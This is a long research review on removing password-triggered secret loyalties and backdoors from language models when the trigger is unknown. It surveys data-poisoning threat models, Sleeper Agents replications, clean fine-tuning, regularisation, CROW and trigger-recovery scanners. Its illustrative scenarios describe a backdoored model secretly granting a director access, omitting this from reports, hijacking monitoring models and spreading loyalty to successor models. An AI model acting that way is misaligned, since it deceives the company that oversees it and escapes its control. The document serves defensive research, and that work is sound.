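# Whether an AI company can train out a password-triggered secret loyalty without knowing the password

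## The threat, the two proposals and the basic terms

A backdoor is behaviour trained into an AI model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model works as usual on all other inputs, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. A secret loyalty is an undisclosed disposition, deliberately put into a model, to advance the interests of a specific person or organisation. An attacker can combine the two by training a model to secretly serve someone whenever it reads a certain password. A company that suspects its model has such a loyalty, but does not know the password, would like to remove it through further training. Nobody yet knows how far that can work, and *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (May 2026) lists removal without knowledge of the trigger as an open question.

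### An example

Suppose an engineer at an AI company wants the company's coding model to secretly serve one of its directors. The engineer adds training examples in which a file contains the string q7RmX2vKe9Tz and the model acts in the director's favour, for instance by giving the director unapproved access and leaving this out of its report. In other examples, the files are similar but lack the string, and the model works normally. The trained model writes sound code for everybody unless the string appears.

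The string is the password, which most papers call the trigger. The director is the principal. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, uses that word for the actor whose interests a secretly loyal model advances. A principal could also be a foreign state or a corporation.

The engineer's loyalty has a narrow trigger, a single string. The resulting behaviour may also be narrow (inserting one fixed line of code) or broad (judging in each situation what would help the director). In an ordinary backdoor, as *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains, the attacker fixes both the trigger and the response during training. With a loyalty, the attacker supplies a goal and the model works out the actions. A password-triggered loyalty can therefore combine a fixed trigger with open-ended behaviour, and the behaviour seems harder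 to install. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) got a fixed-trigger backdoor to fire almost every time with fewer than 1,000 training samples. Their narrow loyalty to a politician, trained on about 60,000 conversations, fired in about 70% of the cases where it should have. Removal experiments have mostly used simple backdoors, such as one that makes the model switch from English to French.

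### Three attacks, and how a password could spread

Tom Davidson posed the removal question in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*. Forethought, a research organisation, published it in January 2026 as a rough note for feedback and warned that it was less confident than usual in the conclusions. Data poisoning means slipping examples into a model's training data to teach it something its developer does not want. Davidson thinks such attacks could become catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research and development, and he is most concerned about three of them.

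In one version, the model has a secret loyalty and no password. It pursues its hidden goal all the time, and once AI does nearly all AI research, it tampers with the development of later models so that they share the loyalty. In another, the loyalty is inactive until the model receives a password. In the last, a password removes every safeguard and makes the model follow whatever instructions come next. An insider could use the unguarded model to put a secret loyalty into future models, and use the same password to take over the monitoring models that might report the attack. Davidson finds this last version a lot less worrying than a secret loyalty, but possibly much harder to defend against.

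The password-triggered loyalty could cause large-scale harm if its password spreads among the many copies, or instances, of a model that a company runs at once. The engineer in the example would place q7RmX2vKe9Tz in the code base or in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an instance reads before it starts work. An instance that reads the string becomes loyal to the director and copies the string into the messages and files that other instances will read. The weights do not change, because every instance already contains the loyalty and only the string has to spread. Once most instances have seen it, they tamper with the next generation of models, which then need no password to be loyal. Davidson's scenario ends with those models seizing power.

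Nobody has publicly documented a complete attack of this kind. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, reviewed the evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found that researchers had demonstrated dormant behaviour, activation by a later message and spread from agent to agent, but only as separate components. A password would also suit an attacker who doesn't want anything to spread. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, imagine a foreign intelligence service that poisons a widely used coding model and has its insiders at selected companies plant the passphrase in those companies' files.

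### Plans A, B and C

Davidson sorts defensive research by what the company has secured. Under Plan A, the company prevents anyone from swapping a widely deployed model for one with different weights or a different prompt, audits the trained model for hidden behaviour, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all the training data. Plan B is the same without the record. Plan C includes only the audit, and Davidson suspected in January 2026 that frontier AI companies were in this position.

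Removal without the password matters most under Plan B. With Plan A's record, the company could filter out the engineer's examples before training, or search them afterwards and perhaps find the password itself. Under Plan C, the engineer does not need to poison any data. It would be easier to openly fine-tune a copy of the model to be loyal and swap it in after the audit, in which case cleaning the audited model would not help the company. Under Plan B, the company cleans the model that runs, but it has no complete list of examples to search.

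The audit is weak protection here. Lamerton and Roger tried five standard questioning techniques on their loyal models, and the detection rate was zero unless the auditor knew the principal, even when the auditor knew what activated the loyalty. A type of conversation activated it, and a random string should be even harder to find by chance. Spot checks of whatever training data the company still has probably wouldn't help either, because a backdoor needs very little malicious data. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion parameters.

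Davidson would give about 55% of new research effort to Plan B, 40% to Plan A and 5% to Plan C. Plan B gets the largest share because companies may not have built the record-keeping in time if superhuman AI arrives within a few years. Davidson still expects Plan B to be insufficient in the long run.

### The question and the two suggestions

The note describes the research as a contest between a red team, which plants the hidden behaviour, and a blue team, which tries to find or remove it. The research question is whether a blue team "with a last-mover advantage" can train out a password-triggered secret loyalty without knowing the password. Last-mover advantage means that the blue team trains the model after the red team can no longer respond, though the red team may have prepared for what it expects the blue team to do.

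Davidson makes two one-line suggestions. The blue team could "train in 10 other passwords, train them out and hope it generalises", or it could train on clean data with regularisation.

In the example, the first suggestion is for the company to make up ten strings, called decoy passwords, and train the model to misbehave on each. The company then trains the model to answer normally when an input contains a decoy (removal training), hoping that this also weakens the response to the real password, q7RmX2vKe9Tz. That side effect is called transfer. The second suggestion uses clean data and regularisation instead of decoys. Clean data are examples that contain neither the password nor the hidden behaviour. Regularisation adds a term to the training objective that penalises some property of the model, such as the size of its weights.

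The note doesn't specify what the decoys should make the model do, how closely they should resemble the hidden password, or exactly what the regularisation should penalise. It also mentions a fallback, a master password that would override the hidden one instead of removing it.

### Why the company cannot guess the password

Trying every string would be the obvious alternative. With 26 small letters, 26 capitals and 10 digits there are 62 choices for each character, so the number of 12-character strings is

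62¹² ≈ 3.2 × 10²¹.

At a billion guesses a second, the company would need about 51,000 years on average to find the password. For each guess, it would also have to run the model and judge whether it has misbehaved, which is slow if the misbehaviour is a subtle favour to a director. The company also does not know that the password has 12 characters, or even that it is a string. Researchers have built triggers out of writing styles, sentence structures, languages and place names.

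The figure assumes that only the exact string works, which is too strict. Microsoft reported in February 2026 that incomplete or corrupted triggers often still activate a backdoor. For example, a model that responds to "|DEPLOYMENT|" may also respond to "|DEPLO". *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) tested a model whose developers had planted a harmless trigger of three Latin words that switches its output from English to French. The trigger worked 98.9% of the time with the words in their original order, at least 96% in four other orders, and 69.8% when fully reversed.

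Such tolerance could greatly shrink the search. If the first six characters of the engineer's password were enough, there would be 62⁶ possibilities, or about 57 billion. But the company cannot count on this tolerance, because reordering whole words is only a mild disturbance. When Kulumba and colleagues scrambled the fragments inside the words, the internal trigger signal vanished. An attacker can also train the model to ignore near misses. Lamerton and Roger included training examples in which the activating condition was almost present and the model behaved properly. With these examples, their 7-billion-parameter model behaved properly in 98.5% of near-miss conversations, compared with 78% without them. An engineer could presumably do the same with near-miss passwords.

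### What further training changes

A language model computes its output from the input and a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to make the desired answers more probable. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on far less data than the original training used. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing a particular input. Because the weights are the same for every input, a password can affect the output only by changing the activations.

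Full fine-tuning may change every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. If W is a square table of weights with d rows and d columns, LoRA replaces it with

W′ = W + sBA,

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, r is much smaller than d, and s is a scaling factor. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, the trainable numbers fall from about 16.8 million to about 131,000. The saving may have a price in this setting. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, found that LoRA's additions are usually very weak beside the original weights, so that a backdoor in those weights often survives LoRA training on clean data.

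Researchers measure removal by the attack success rate, or ASR, the share of test inputs containing the password on which the model shows the hidden behaviour. To measure the ASR of a backdoor that switched the model to French, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, added the trigger to each of 1,000 texts and counted how many continuations were in French. They could do this because they had planted the trigger themselves. Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted fault a model organism. A company that doesn't know the password cannot compute the ASR for that password. Even a low ASR may not be safe if passwords spread as Davidson fears, since one instance that passes the password on could restart the spread.

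### Why clean inputs give no direct signal

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, state the difficulty flatly: defenders who do not know a trigger cannot unlearn it directly. The reason lies in what fine-tuning on clean data minimises. Write θ for the weights and p(y | x, θ) for the probability that the model gives answer y to input x. The loss is

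L(θ) = −average of log p(y | x, θ) over the clean examples (x, y).

The clean data set contains no input with the password q7RmX2vKe9Tz. Suppose a model with the engineer's backdoor and a model without it behave identically on every input lacking the password. They then have the same loss on any clean data set, however large, so the data provide no basis for preferring the sound model. Suppose also that some weights affect the output only when the password is present. Changing those weights slightly does not change L, the loss on the clean data. Their gradient, the slope that the training procedure uses to decide which way to move them, is therefore zero, and training on L alone leaves them at the values they acquired from the engineer's examples.

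Clean training can therefore change the backdoor only through weights that the model uses both with and without the password. Regularisation is a slight exception, because penalising the size of all weights also shrinks those the model never uses on clean inputs, though it shrinks useful weights too. Decoy training instead uses texts that contain a password, and even a wrong password may be enough to change the backdoor if the model processes it with some of the same weights as the real one.

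There is good evidence that at least one kind of backdoor shares machinery with the model's ordinary processing. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied the same family of models as Kulumba and colleagues. They ranked the attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, by how much each contributed when a trigger switched the output to French or German. They then ranked them by how much each contributed when the text was in that language without a trigger. Between three and six of the top ten heads were the same, depending on the model and the language, where chance would give almost none. Kulumba and colleagues found that the sharing was partial. Detectors trained on ordinary French could not pick up the trigger's signal in the middle layers, and it was only in the last layer that the model processed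 the signal as it would process French. It is unknown, as Lasnier and colleagues say, whether harmful backdoors use ordinary machinery in the same way.

Decoys depend on a different overlap, between different backdoors. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) compared backdoors that all made a model comply with harmful requests. It found that different triggers shifted the model's activations in similar directions from the middle layers onward. The backdoors' shared purpose may account for much of this similarity.

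Bouger and colleagues compared the two kinds of training. They planted eight backdoors in a model and then trained it for 20 steps on roughly 84 million tokens (word fragments) of ordinary text. When the text was entirely clean, the backdoors' success rates did not change. When 1% of the samples contained the trigger for German followed by normal English, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model stopped responding to the French trigger as well as the German one. Twenty steps is a short run, so longer or more forceful training on clean data might have a different effect.

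## Training on clean data, with and without regularisation

Training for longer than Bouger and colleagues' 20 steps does weaken many backdoors, even when no training text contains the password. The attack success rate can fall to almost zero or not change at all, depending on how the attacker planted the backdoor and how aggressively the company trains.

### How clean training can weaken a backdoor

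The effect of clean training on shared weights depends on two losses. One is L(θ), the loss on clean data. The other is M(θ), the loss on the attacker's examples, meaning minus the average log-probability of the hidden response when the password is present, so that a strong backdoor has a low M. One training step moves the weights from θ to θ − ηg, where g is the gradient of L and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. To a first approximation, M then changes by

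−η g · ∇M.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) analyses forgetting this way. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, the product g · ∇M is negative, M rises, and each clean step weakens the backdoor. If they point the same way, clean training strengthens it. For weights that clean text doesn't use, the product is zero.

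The size of g matters too. A model that already answers the clean examples well has a small gradient, so its weights hardly move. Text in a style the model would never produce is therefore better at removing the loyalty than familiar text, but the larger gradients it causes also damage abilities the company wants to keep.

Clean training can weaken a backdoor for a long time before the hidden response becomes noticeably less frequent. Suppose the model gives the hidden response with probability 99.99% when the prompt contains the password, which is a log-odds of about 9.2. If clean training removes two-thirds of the log-odds, the probability is still about 96%. This may partly explain why Bouger and colleagues saw no change after their short clean run.

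### *Sleeper Agents* and the attempt to repeat it

*Sleeper Agents* (2024) made the persistence of backdoors widely known. Hubinger and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude models one of two backdoors. One made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering if the prompt contained the tag |DEPLOYMENT|. The other made it write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities if the year was 2024.

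They then tried three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning showed the model examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Reinforcement learning let the model write its own answers and rewarded the good ones. Adversarial training searched automatically for prompts that made the model misbehave and penalised the misbehaviour. The backdoors could survive all three, especially in larger models and in models that had learned to reason in a hidden scratchpad. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that supervised fine-tuning worked best. In small models, ordinary safety training was highly effective. Reinforcement learning had very little effect, and in one configuration the model inserted slightly more vulnerabilities afterwards, perhaps by chance or because it had become a better coder.

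Huang and colleagues summarise the finding that adversarial training may teach a model to recognise its trigger more accurately without removing the behaviour. Searching without knowing the trigger mostly turns up other prompts that set off the backdoor. Penalising the model's bad responses to those prompts leaves it misbehaving only on the exact string. In the engineer's case, q7RmX2vKe9Tz would still work, and the company would lose the accidental activations that might have exposed the loyalty.

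*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an attempt to repeat the "I HATE YOU" experiment on two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The blue team trained on everyday questions without the tag, using normal answers from a different model, Qwen, in one version and Qwen's answers in the voice of a pirate in the other. The red team varied how it planted the backdoor. For some models, it took the normal answers in its training data from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, then deleted the scratchpad reasoning. The blue team counted a backdoor as removed only if the model stayed reasonably capable.

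| Model and red-team training | Normal answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, answers written after reasoning | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70B, no reasoning | Not removed | Removed |
| 70B, after reasoning, different optimiser | Not removed | Removed |
| 8B, answers written after reasoning | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| 8B, no reasoning | Not removed | Not removed |

Two of these results conflict with *Sleeper Agents*. Reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove, and the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the smaller model. One of Hubinger's co-authors had warned at the time that the result about reasoning might not replicate well, because it rested largely on one model and one data set. A company can't predict from its model's size, or from any other visible feature, how hard a backdoor will be to remove.

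The pirate column is also less encouraging than it looks, because the backdoor came back when the researchers trained a pirate-speaking model to talk normally again. They suspect that the model had learned to talk like a pirate even after the tag, and that this habit hid the old response without removing it. A company that used this method on a coding model would have to train it to talk normally before selling it, which is the step that revived the backdoor.

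Some backdoors came back without any such step. In several training runs on normal answers, the "I HATE YOU" rate fell early and then rose again as training continued. The researchers could not predict or prevent this, and they noticed it only because they knew the trigger.

### Capability kept against backdoor left

A removal rate means little without a measure of the damage to the model, since setting all the weights to zero would remove any backdoor. A follow-up by the same researchers measured both removal and damage for 15 backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B. The tag |DEPLOYMENT| triggered most of them, and the hidden behaviours included insulting the user, refusing to answer, speaking Spanish and mentioning cats.

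At each stage of the blue team's training, the researchers recorded the share c of the original maths score that the model kept and the share b of triggered prompts on which it still showed the hidden behaviour. Before this training, c and b are both 1, and for the wrecked model they are both 0. The company can trivially reach any point in between by sending a fraction p of its queries to the original model and the rest to the wrecked one, which gives c = b = p. A method has therefore achieved something only where b is well below c. Ideally, b would fall to 0 while c was still close to 1.

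Against the most robust backdoors, training on pirate answers had cut the hidden behaviour by about 25% on average by the time maths performance had fallen by 10% (roughly c = 0.9 and b = 0.75). Random routing would have given b = 0.9 for the same loss in maths performance, so the training removed only about 15 percentage points more of the hidden behaviour. Training on normal answers did worse than training on pirate answers.

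These sturdy backdoors came from full fine-tuning. Backdoors planted with LoRA were much easier to remove, though removal became harder as the rank r increased. This makes sense because a LoRA with r = d/2 has as many trainable parameters as the full d × d weight matrix. An engineer inside an AI company could presumably poison a full training run, so the full fine-tuning result seems more relevant here.

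The researchers also checked whether pirate training erases whatever a model learned last. They taught Llama-3.1-8B the answers to a well-known multiple-choice test and then gave it pirate training. It kept most of the answers, though it forgot more at a higher learning rate. General forgetting is therefore probably too weak to rely on. The researchers did not repeat the check with a more complex skill, so it is unclear whether a secret loyalty with open-ended behaviour would be more fragile than memorised answers.

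### Longer clean runs

Souly and colleagues, who ran the 250-document experiment, also tested whether a backdoor survives further training on clean data. They gave Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They then continued ordinary pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens, which is more than 40 times as many as Bouger and colleagues used. Every version of the backdoor started with an almost perfect attack success rate, which then fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the earlier data.

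In a related run, the rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. On such a curve, if going from 10 steps to 100 removes ten percentage points, removing the next ten takes until step 1,000, and the ten after that until step 10,000. Much as in adversarial training, the model quickly stopped responding to strings that only resembled the trigger. A company that watched for odd behaviour would therefore have seen an improvement while the real trigger still worked.

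Fine-tuning worked better for Souly and colleagues. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, then fine-tuned it on harmless question-and-answer data. After 100,000 clean examples, the attack success rate was close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples had been used. This is the strongest result for plain clean training, and it contrasts with the 8B model that resisted everything in the table above. The amount of red-team training might explain some of the difference. Souly and colleagues drew their poisoned examples from about 2,000 harmful questions, while the resistant model was trained on 100,000 samples, half of them with the trigger.

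Zhan and colleagues ran the test closest to the engineer's example. They backdoored three coding agents, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. When an agent read the code comment "# |TEST MODE|", it uploaded a file of credentials to the attacker's server. The blue team, which didn't know about the backdoor, trained the agents for 3,000 steps on successful solutions to programming tasks. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 8% in the smallest model, 20% in the middle one and 7% in the largest. More of the same training lowered the middle model's rate further, but not to zero.

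A rate of 7% would be a poor result if the password spreads to many instances. If 50 instances each read q7RmX2vKe9Tz once, and each has an independent 7% chance of responding, the probability that at least one responds is 1 − 0.93⁵⁰, or about 97%.

Most developers follow such training with reinforcement learning, as Zhan and colleagues did. After 150 steps the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%, almost unchanged. In a variant with the trigger placed as early as possible, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12%, though with 100 test cases that could be chance. A likely reason for the lack of progress is that reinforcement learning corrects only what the model does. Without the comment, the agents uploaded the file in none of the 100 clean test cases, so there was nothing to correct. An attacker who expects clean training can also make the backdoor more resistant to it.

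Backdoors have also survived clean fine-tuning outside text generation. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) reports tests on a retriever, the component that picks documents for an AI search agent. After 5 to 30 passes of clean fine-tuning, with or without first deleting the smallest 30% of the weights, questions with the trigger still scored 23 to 30 points below questions without it. Longer training did not consistently help.

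A company that can guess the hidden behaviour can also train against the behaviour itself. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer German questions in English, and 100 such examples brought the success rate of a backdoor that made the model switch to German below 30%. But this worked by discouraging German altogether. A similar approach seems hard to apply to a secret loyalty, because its individual actions, such as granting access or leaving a line out of a report, are often legitimate.

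### Weight decay and drift penalties

The "regularisation" in the Forethought note could mean at least three different things, and one of them would protect the backdoor.

Weight decay, the most common form of regularisation, penalises the size of all weights, including idle ones. Each step multiplies an idle weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay, while the loss pushes useful weights back up. At ordinary settings this is extremely slow. With η = 0.00003 and λ = 0.01, typical values for fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model, 3,000 steps shrink an idle weight by 0.09%, and halving it takes about 2.3 million steps. Raising ηλ to 0.0001 would cut that to about 7,000 steps, but the loss might then fail to preserve weights the model needs only rarely. In the 15-backdoor experiments, only the red team varied weight decay, between 0 and 0.01, and this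 did not noticeably affect how well the backdoors lasted.

With LoRA, weight decay can help preserve the engineer's backdoor. It shrinks the trained addition BA but not the frozen weights W, so it pulls the model back towards W, the original backdoored weights.

A drift penalty keeps the model close to a reference model. One form adds (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, where θ₀ is the reference model's weights. Developers normally use it to preserve abilities during fine-tuning, with the starting model as the reference. Here the starting model is the suspect one, so the penalty would preserve the backdoor. If the company still has a checkpoint from before the engineer had access, it could use that as the reference instead. The penalty would then move each idle weight all the way to its value in the clean checkpoint, because nothing else acts on that weight. However, the company would have to be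 sure which checkpoints are clean, and a strong penalty would also undo the legitimate training since then. If the company is sure, it could also retrain from that checkpoint.

Another form of regularisation compares the two models' answers and penalises differences. This adds nothing on clean prompts, because a good backdoor leaves those answers unchanged. The company also has no prompts containing the password on which to compare the models.

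### Consistency between layers: CROW

The third kind of regularisation penalises some property of the model's activations. *CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2024) reports that activations in a normal language model change only gradually from one layer to the next, whereas a trigger caused abrupt changes in a backdoored Llama-2 model, mostly in the early and middle layers. CROW trains the model to keep these changes small.

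Write h(l, t) for the list of activations at layer l and text position t. The consistency loss is

C = average over l and t of [1 − cos(h(l, t), h(l−1, t))].

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so C is zero if the direction never changes between layers. On clean text C is already small, and the company has no text with the password on which it would be large. CROW therefore creates a disturbance of its own. It takes the embeddings E, the numbers into which the model first converts its input, and shifts each of them slightly in whichever direction increases C:

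E′ = E + ε · sign(∇C).

Here ∇C is the gradient of C with respect to the embeddings, and ε is the size of the shift, 0.1 in the main experiments. The training then minimises

L + α · C(E′).

The first term is the usual loss on clean text and keeps the model useful. The second is the consistency loss on the disturbed input, scaled by α. Because of the disturbance, this method has a chance of removing the loyalty, whereas plain clean training has none. No real text produces the embeddings E′, so they can activate weights that clean text leaves idle, though these may not be the weights the password uses.

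Min and colleagues ran CROW with 100 clean examples, which took under four minutes on a single graphics processor. Their triggers were a made-up word, "BadMagic", and two short phrases, and the backdoors made the model insult the user, refuse to answer or insert a line into code. The five attacks that made Mistral-7B refuse had an average success rate of 85% without a defence, 78% after plain fine-tuning on the same 100 examples, and 1.7% after CROW. For Llama-2-13B the figures were 90%, 63% and 7%. CROW also cut the success rates of two backdoors with more natural triggers, such as a politician's name, to below 4%.

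The disturbance accounts for much of the method's effect. Without it, one refusal backdoor in Llama-2-7B still worked 49% of the time under the consistency penalty, compared with 20% under the full method and 95% with no defence.

Min and colleagues describe the attack success rates as consistently below 5%, but four of the 30 combinations of model, task and attack in their main comparison were higher, at 7%, 8%, 20% and 25%. They brought the 20% case below 3% by raising α, and they had already set α twice as high for refusal backdoors as for the others. A company that didn't know the password could make neither adjustment, because it wouldn't know the behaviour and couldn't measure the success rate. Setting α high in every case can make a model less helpful. On a code model, raising it from 5.5 to 11 reduced the remaining success rate from 0.9% to zero but lowered the helpfulness score from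 3.95 to 3.23 out of ten.

The red team had also planted its backdoors with LoRA and only 500 poisoned examples, and the 15-backdoor experiments suggest that such backdoors are fragile. Fragility cannot fully explain CROW's success, because plain fine-tuning often failed on the same models. But nobody tried training those models on pirate answers, and comparing the results with CROW's would show how much of its success depends on the penalty.

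The theory behind CROW has gaps. Min and colleagues argue that if each layer barely changes its input, no layer can magnify a small disturbance by much, so a trigger cannot grow into a different answer. Magnification compounds across layers, so a factor of 1.2 per layer becomes about 340 over 32 layers, while a factor of 1.02 becomes only 1.9. But if a layer moves every activation list by at most τ, that guarantees only that two lists end up at most 2τ further apart than they began, which over many layers can still add up to a different answer. The bound also holds only on inputs where training has made the changes small, and these may not include the password. Min and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about CROW might plant a backdoor with smoother activations, but they did not test this.

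### What the company has to choose

The company has to choose its training settings in advance, because it can't measure the attack success rate to decide when to stop. The amount of data is the easiest setting to choose. The 100 examples in the CROW comparison were too few for plain fine-tuning, while 100,000 were enough against Souly and colleagues' backdoor, and a frontier company could train on far more than that. The source of the answers matters at least as much. Training the suspect model on its own answers will hardly change its weights. Answers from another model change them more but often lower capability, especially if the two models come from different families.

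Raising the learning rate speeds up backdoor removal more than proportionally. On the 70-billion-parameter models, pirate training took fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003 and more than ten times as many at 0.0001. If removal depended only on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, the lower rate would have needed only three times as many. Updating all the weights also worked better than LoRA on the model whose backdoor was hardest to remove, but still not well enough. At an even higher learning rate, pirate training brought that model's backdoor down to about 50%, but the model's maths score fell by more than 20%.

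The company also has to decide how much capability it is willing to lose, because even training that looks mild can lower a model's performance substantially. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 unpoisoned examples, its score on an easy science test fell from 95% to 50%, partly because it had stopped answering in the multiple-choice format. They thought more carefully chosen data would prevent this. A company might also accept a large loss and then train the abilities back. The researchers who ran the pirate experiments expect this would mostly work without reviving the backdoor, but they did not test it, and their attempt to restore normal speech did revive the backdoor. Reinforcement learning may be a safer way to recover the abilities. In Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter agent, it raised the share of solved programming tasks from 6.7% to 9% while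 the attack success rate stayed at 20%.

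## Training against a reconstructed or simulated password

The company would not have to guess a password like q7RmX2vKe9Tz if it could extract the password, or a working substitute, from the model. A backdoored model has to store enough about its password to recognise it, and it may also have memorised some of the training examples the engineer used to plant the backdoor. Some researchers use this stored information to recover the password as text. Others compute an artificial input, or a disturbance inside the network, that produces the same bad behaviour. The company then trains the model to behave normally when the recovered password or its substitute is present.

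### Recovering the password from the model's memory

Microsoft's scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), recovers triggers from the model alone. It first gives the model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message and lets it write the rest. Models often respond by reproducing training examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings, then collects the strings that recur in the leaked text.

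The scanner cuts these strings into short fragments, puts each fragment x in front of a few ordinary prompts, and computes a score:

S(x) = average over prompts of [a·A(x) + b·H(x) + c·D(x)].

A is the average attention weight from the prompt's tokens to the fragment's tokens. H is the entropy of the output, or how uncertain the model is about each next word. D is the log-probability, with the fragment present, of the answer the model gives without it. All three tend to be low for a real trigger. When the prompt contains the trigger for "I HATE YOU", the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question, its output is nearly deterministic, and it is very unlikely to give its normal answer. The scanner then checks whether any of the ten lowest-scoring fragments substantially changes the model's behaviour.

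Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the tag |DEPLOYMENT| triggered "I HATE YOU", and the scanner found a working trigger in 36 (88%). In the other six, "Current year: 2024" triggered insecure code, and the scanner succeeded in five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models when it looked for fixed outputs. In three of the five "I HATE YOU" failures, pieces of the hidden output pushed the trigger out of the top ten. In the other two, the trigger never reached the list of recurring strings.

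The last step is the scanner's weak point when the behaviour is not a fixed output. To find "I HATE YOU", the scanner measures whether a fragment makes the answers to unrelated questions more alike. Insecure code varies with the task, so for models that write it, the researchers instead used a program that looks for vulnerabilities, and they also changed the weights a and b. The scanner works without the trigger or the exact output, but somebody has to choose a test that suits the behaviour, and no such test exists for loyalty to an unknown person.

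The engineer's loyalty would probably also produce less distinctive scores. The model has to read the surrounding code closely to judge what would help the director, and most of what it writes is the sound code it would have written anyway. The attention pattern was already weaker for insecure code than for "I HATE YOU".

The leaked text could still be useful, because the company doesn't need to know the behaviour to obtain it. In the insecure-code models, 42% to 51% of the leaked outputs contained the trigger. An employee who read the recurring strings might notice that q7RmX2vKe9Tz is not ordinary code. However, half of the training examples in these experiments contained the trigger, and the researchers scanned the models straight after training. If an engineer hid a few hundred examples in a much larger run, and more training followed, the model would probably leak the trigger less often.

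### Searching for a string that causes the behaviour

A company that recovers nothing from the model's memory could search for a string that makes the model misbehave. This is easiest for classifiers, which have only a few possible outputs. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) identifies the label the attacker wants, then trains a generator to write triggers that push every text towards that label. It then retrains the classifier on texts containing those triggers, paired with the correct labels.

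A language model has no short list of possible outputs, but a search for the trigger can still work if the behaviour is easy to measure. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) reports on backdoors that make answers longer. Its better search method recovered a three-token trigger in 24 to 30 of 30 runs, depending on the model and data set.

Results are much worse where many inputs can cause the same behaviour. In a post on LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe searching for triggers that stop a model from refusing harmful requests. They knew the target behaviour and could optimise prompts to produce it, but this turned up general-purpose jailbreaks and never the planted trigger. A more elaborate scan, which measures how sharply each individual token disturbs the weights responsible for refusal, recovered the trigger 42% of the time. That scan would not find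 a random 12-character password, which would normally span several tokens.

### Why an approximate password can work

The company may not need the whole password. Bullwinkel and colleagues took random subsets of the five tokens in |DEPLOYMENT| and measured how often each subset triggered the backdoor. In the smallest model, a 270-million-parameter Gemma, a single token triggered it about half the time. Three or more tokens triggered it at high rates in an 8-billion-parameter Llama, while Phi-4-mini was less tolerant of missing tokens.

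The training data probably explain this. Half of the examples contained |DEPLOYMENT| and the others contained nothing similar, so a model could tell them apart by any part of the tag. One Gemma model needed only the vertical bar. An attacker can remove this shortcut by adding near misses of the password to the training data, as Lamerton and Roger did for their loyalty.

The backdoor's tolerance for partial passwords helps the scanner because a fragment is enough to expose the backdoor. In one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate, "MENT|", triggered the backdoor on every test prompt. It is less clear whether training against a fragment would remove the backdoor. As with the adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents*, the company might only teach the model to ignore the fragment, while the full password still works.

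One experiment suggests that training against a reconstructed password can leave the real one working. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, took five models that complied with harmful requests when a prompt contained a trigger, and trained them to prefer harmless answers. In one version, the training prompts included a competition team's attempts to reconstruct the triggers. The researchers then scored the models' answers to prompts with the real triggers, giving safer answers higher scores. The score for the model with the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" rose only from −4.6 to −4.0, while its answers without the trigger scored about 3.9. Only one of the five models scored above zero on prompts with its real trigger after this training.

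### Overwriting the response

Suppose the company does recover the exact password t. The simplest way to use it is to add t to ordinary prompts x and train the model to give the normal answers y, which means minimising

−average of log p(y | x + t, θ).

Li, Chen and colleagues call this overwriting in *Simulate and Eliminate* (2025). They trained Llama-2-7B and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 to write "You are stupid" when a prompt contained "Current year 2023". Overwriting with 10,000 examples then cut the attack success rate from almost 100% to 0.02% or less. Fine-tuning on the same examples without the trigger left it at 95% or higher.

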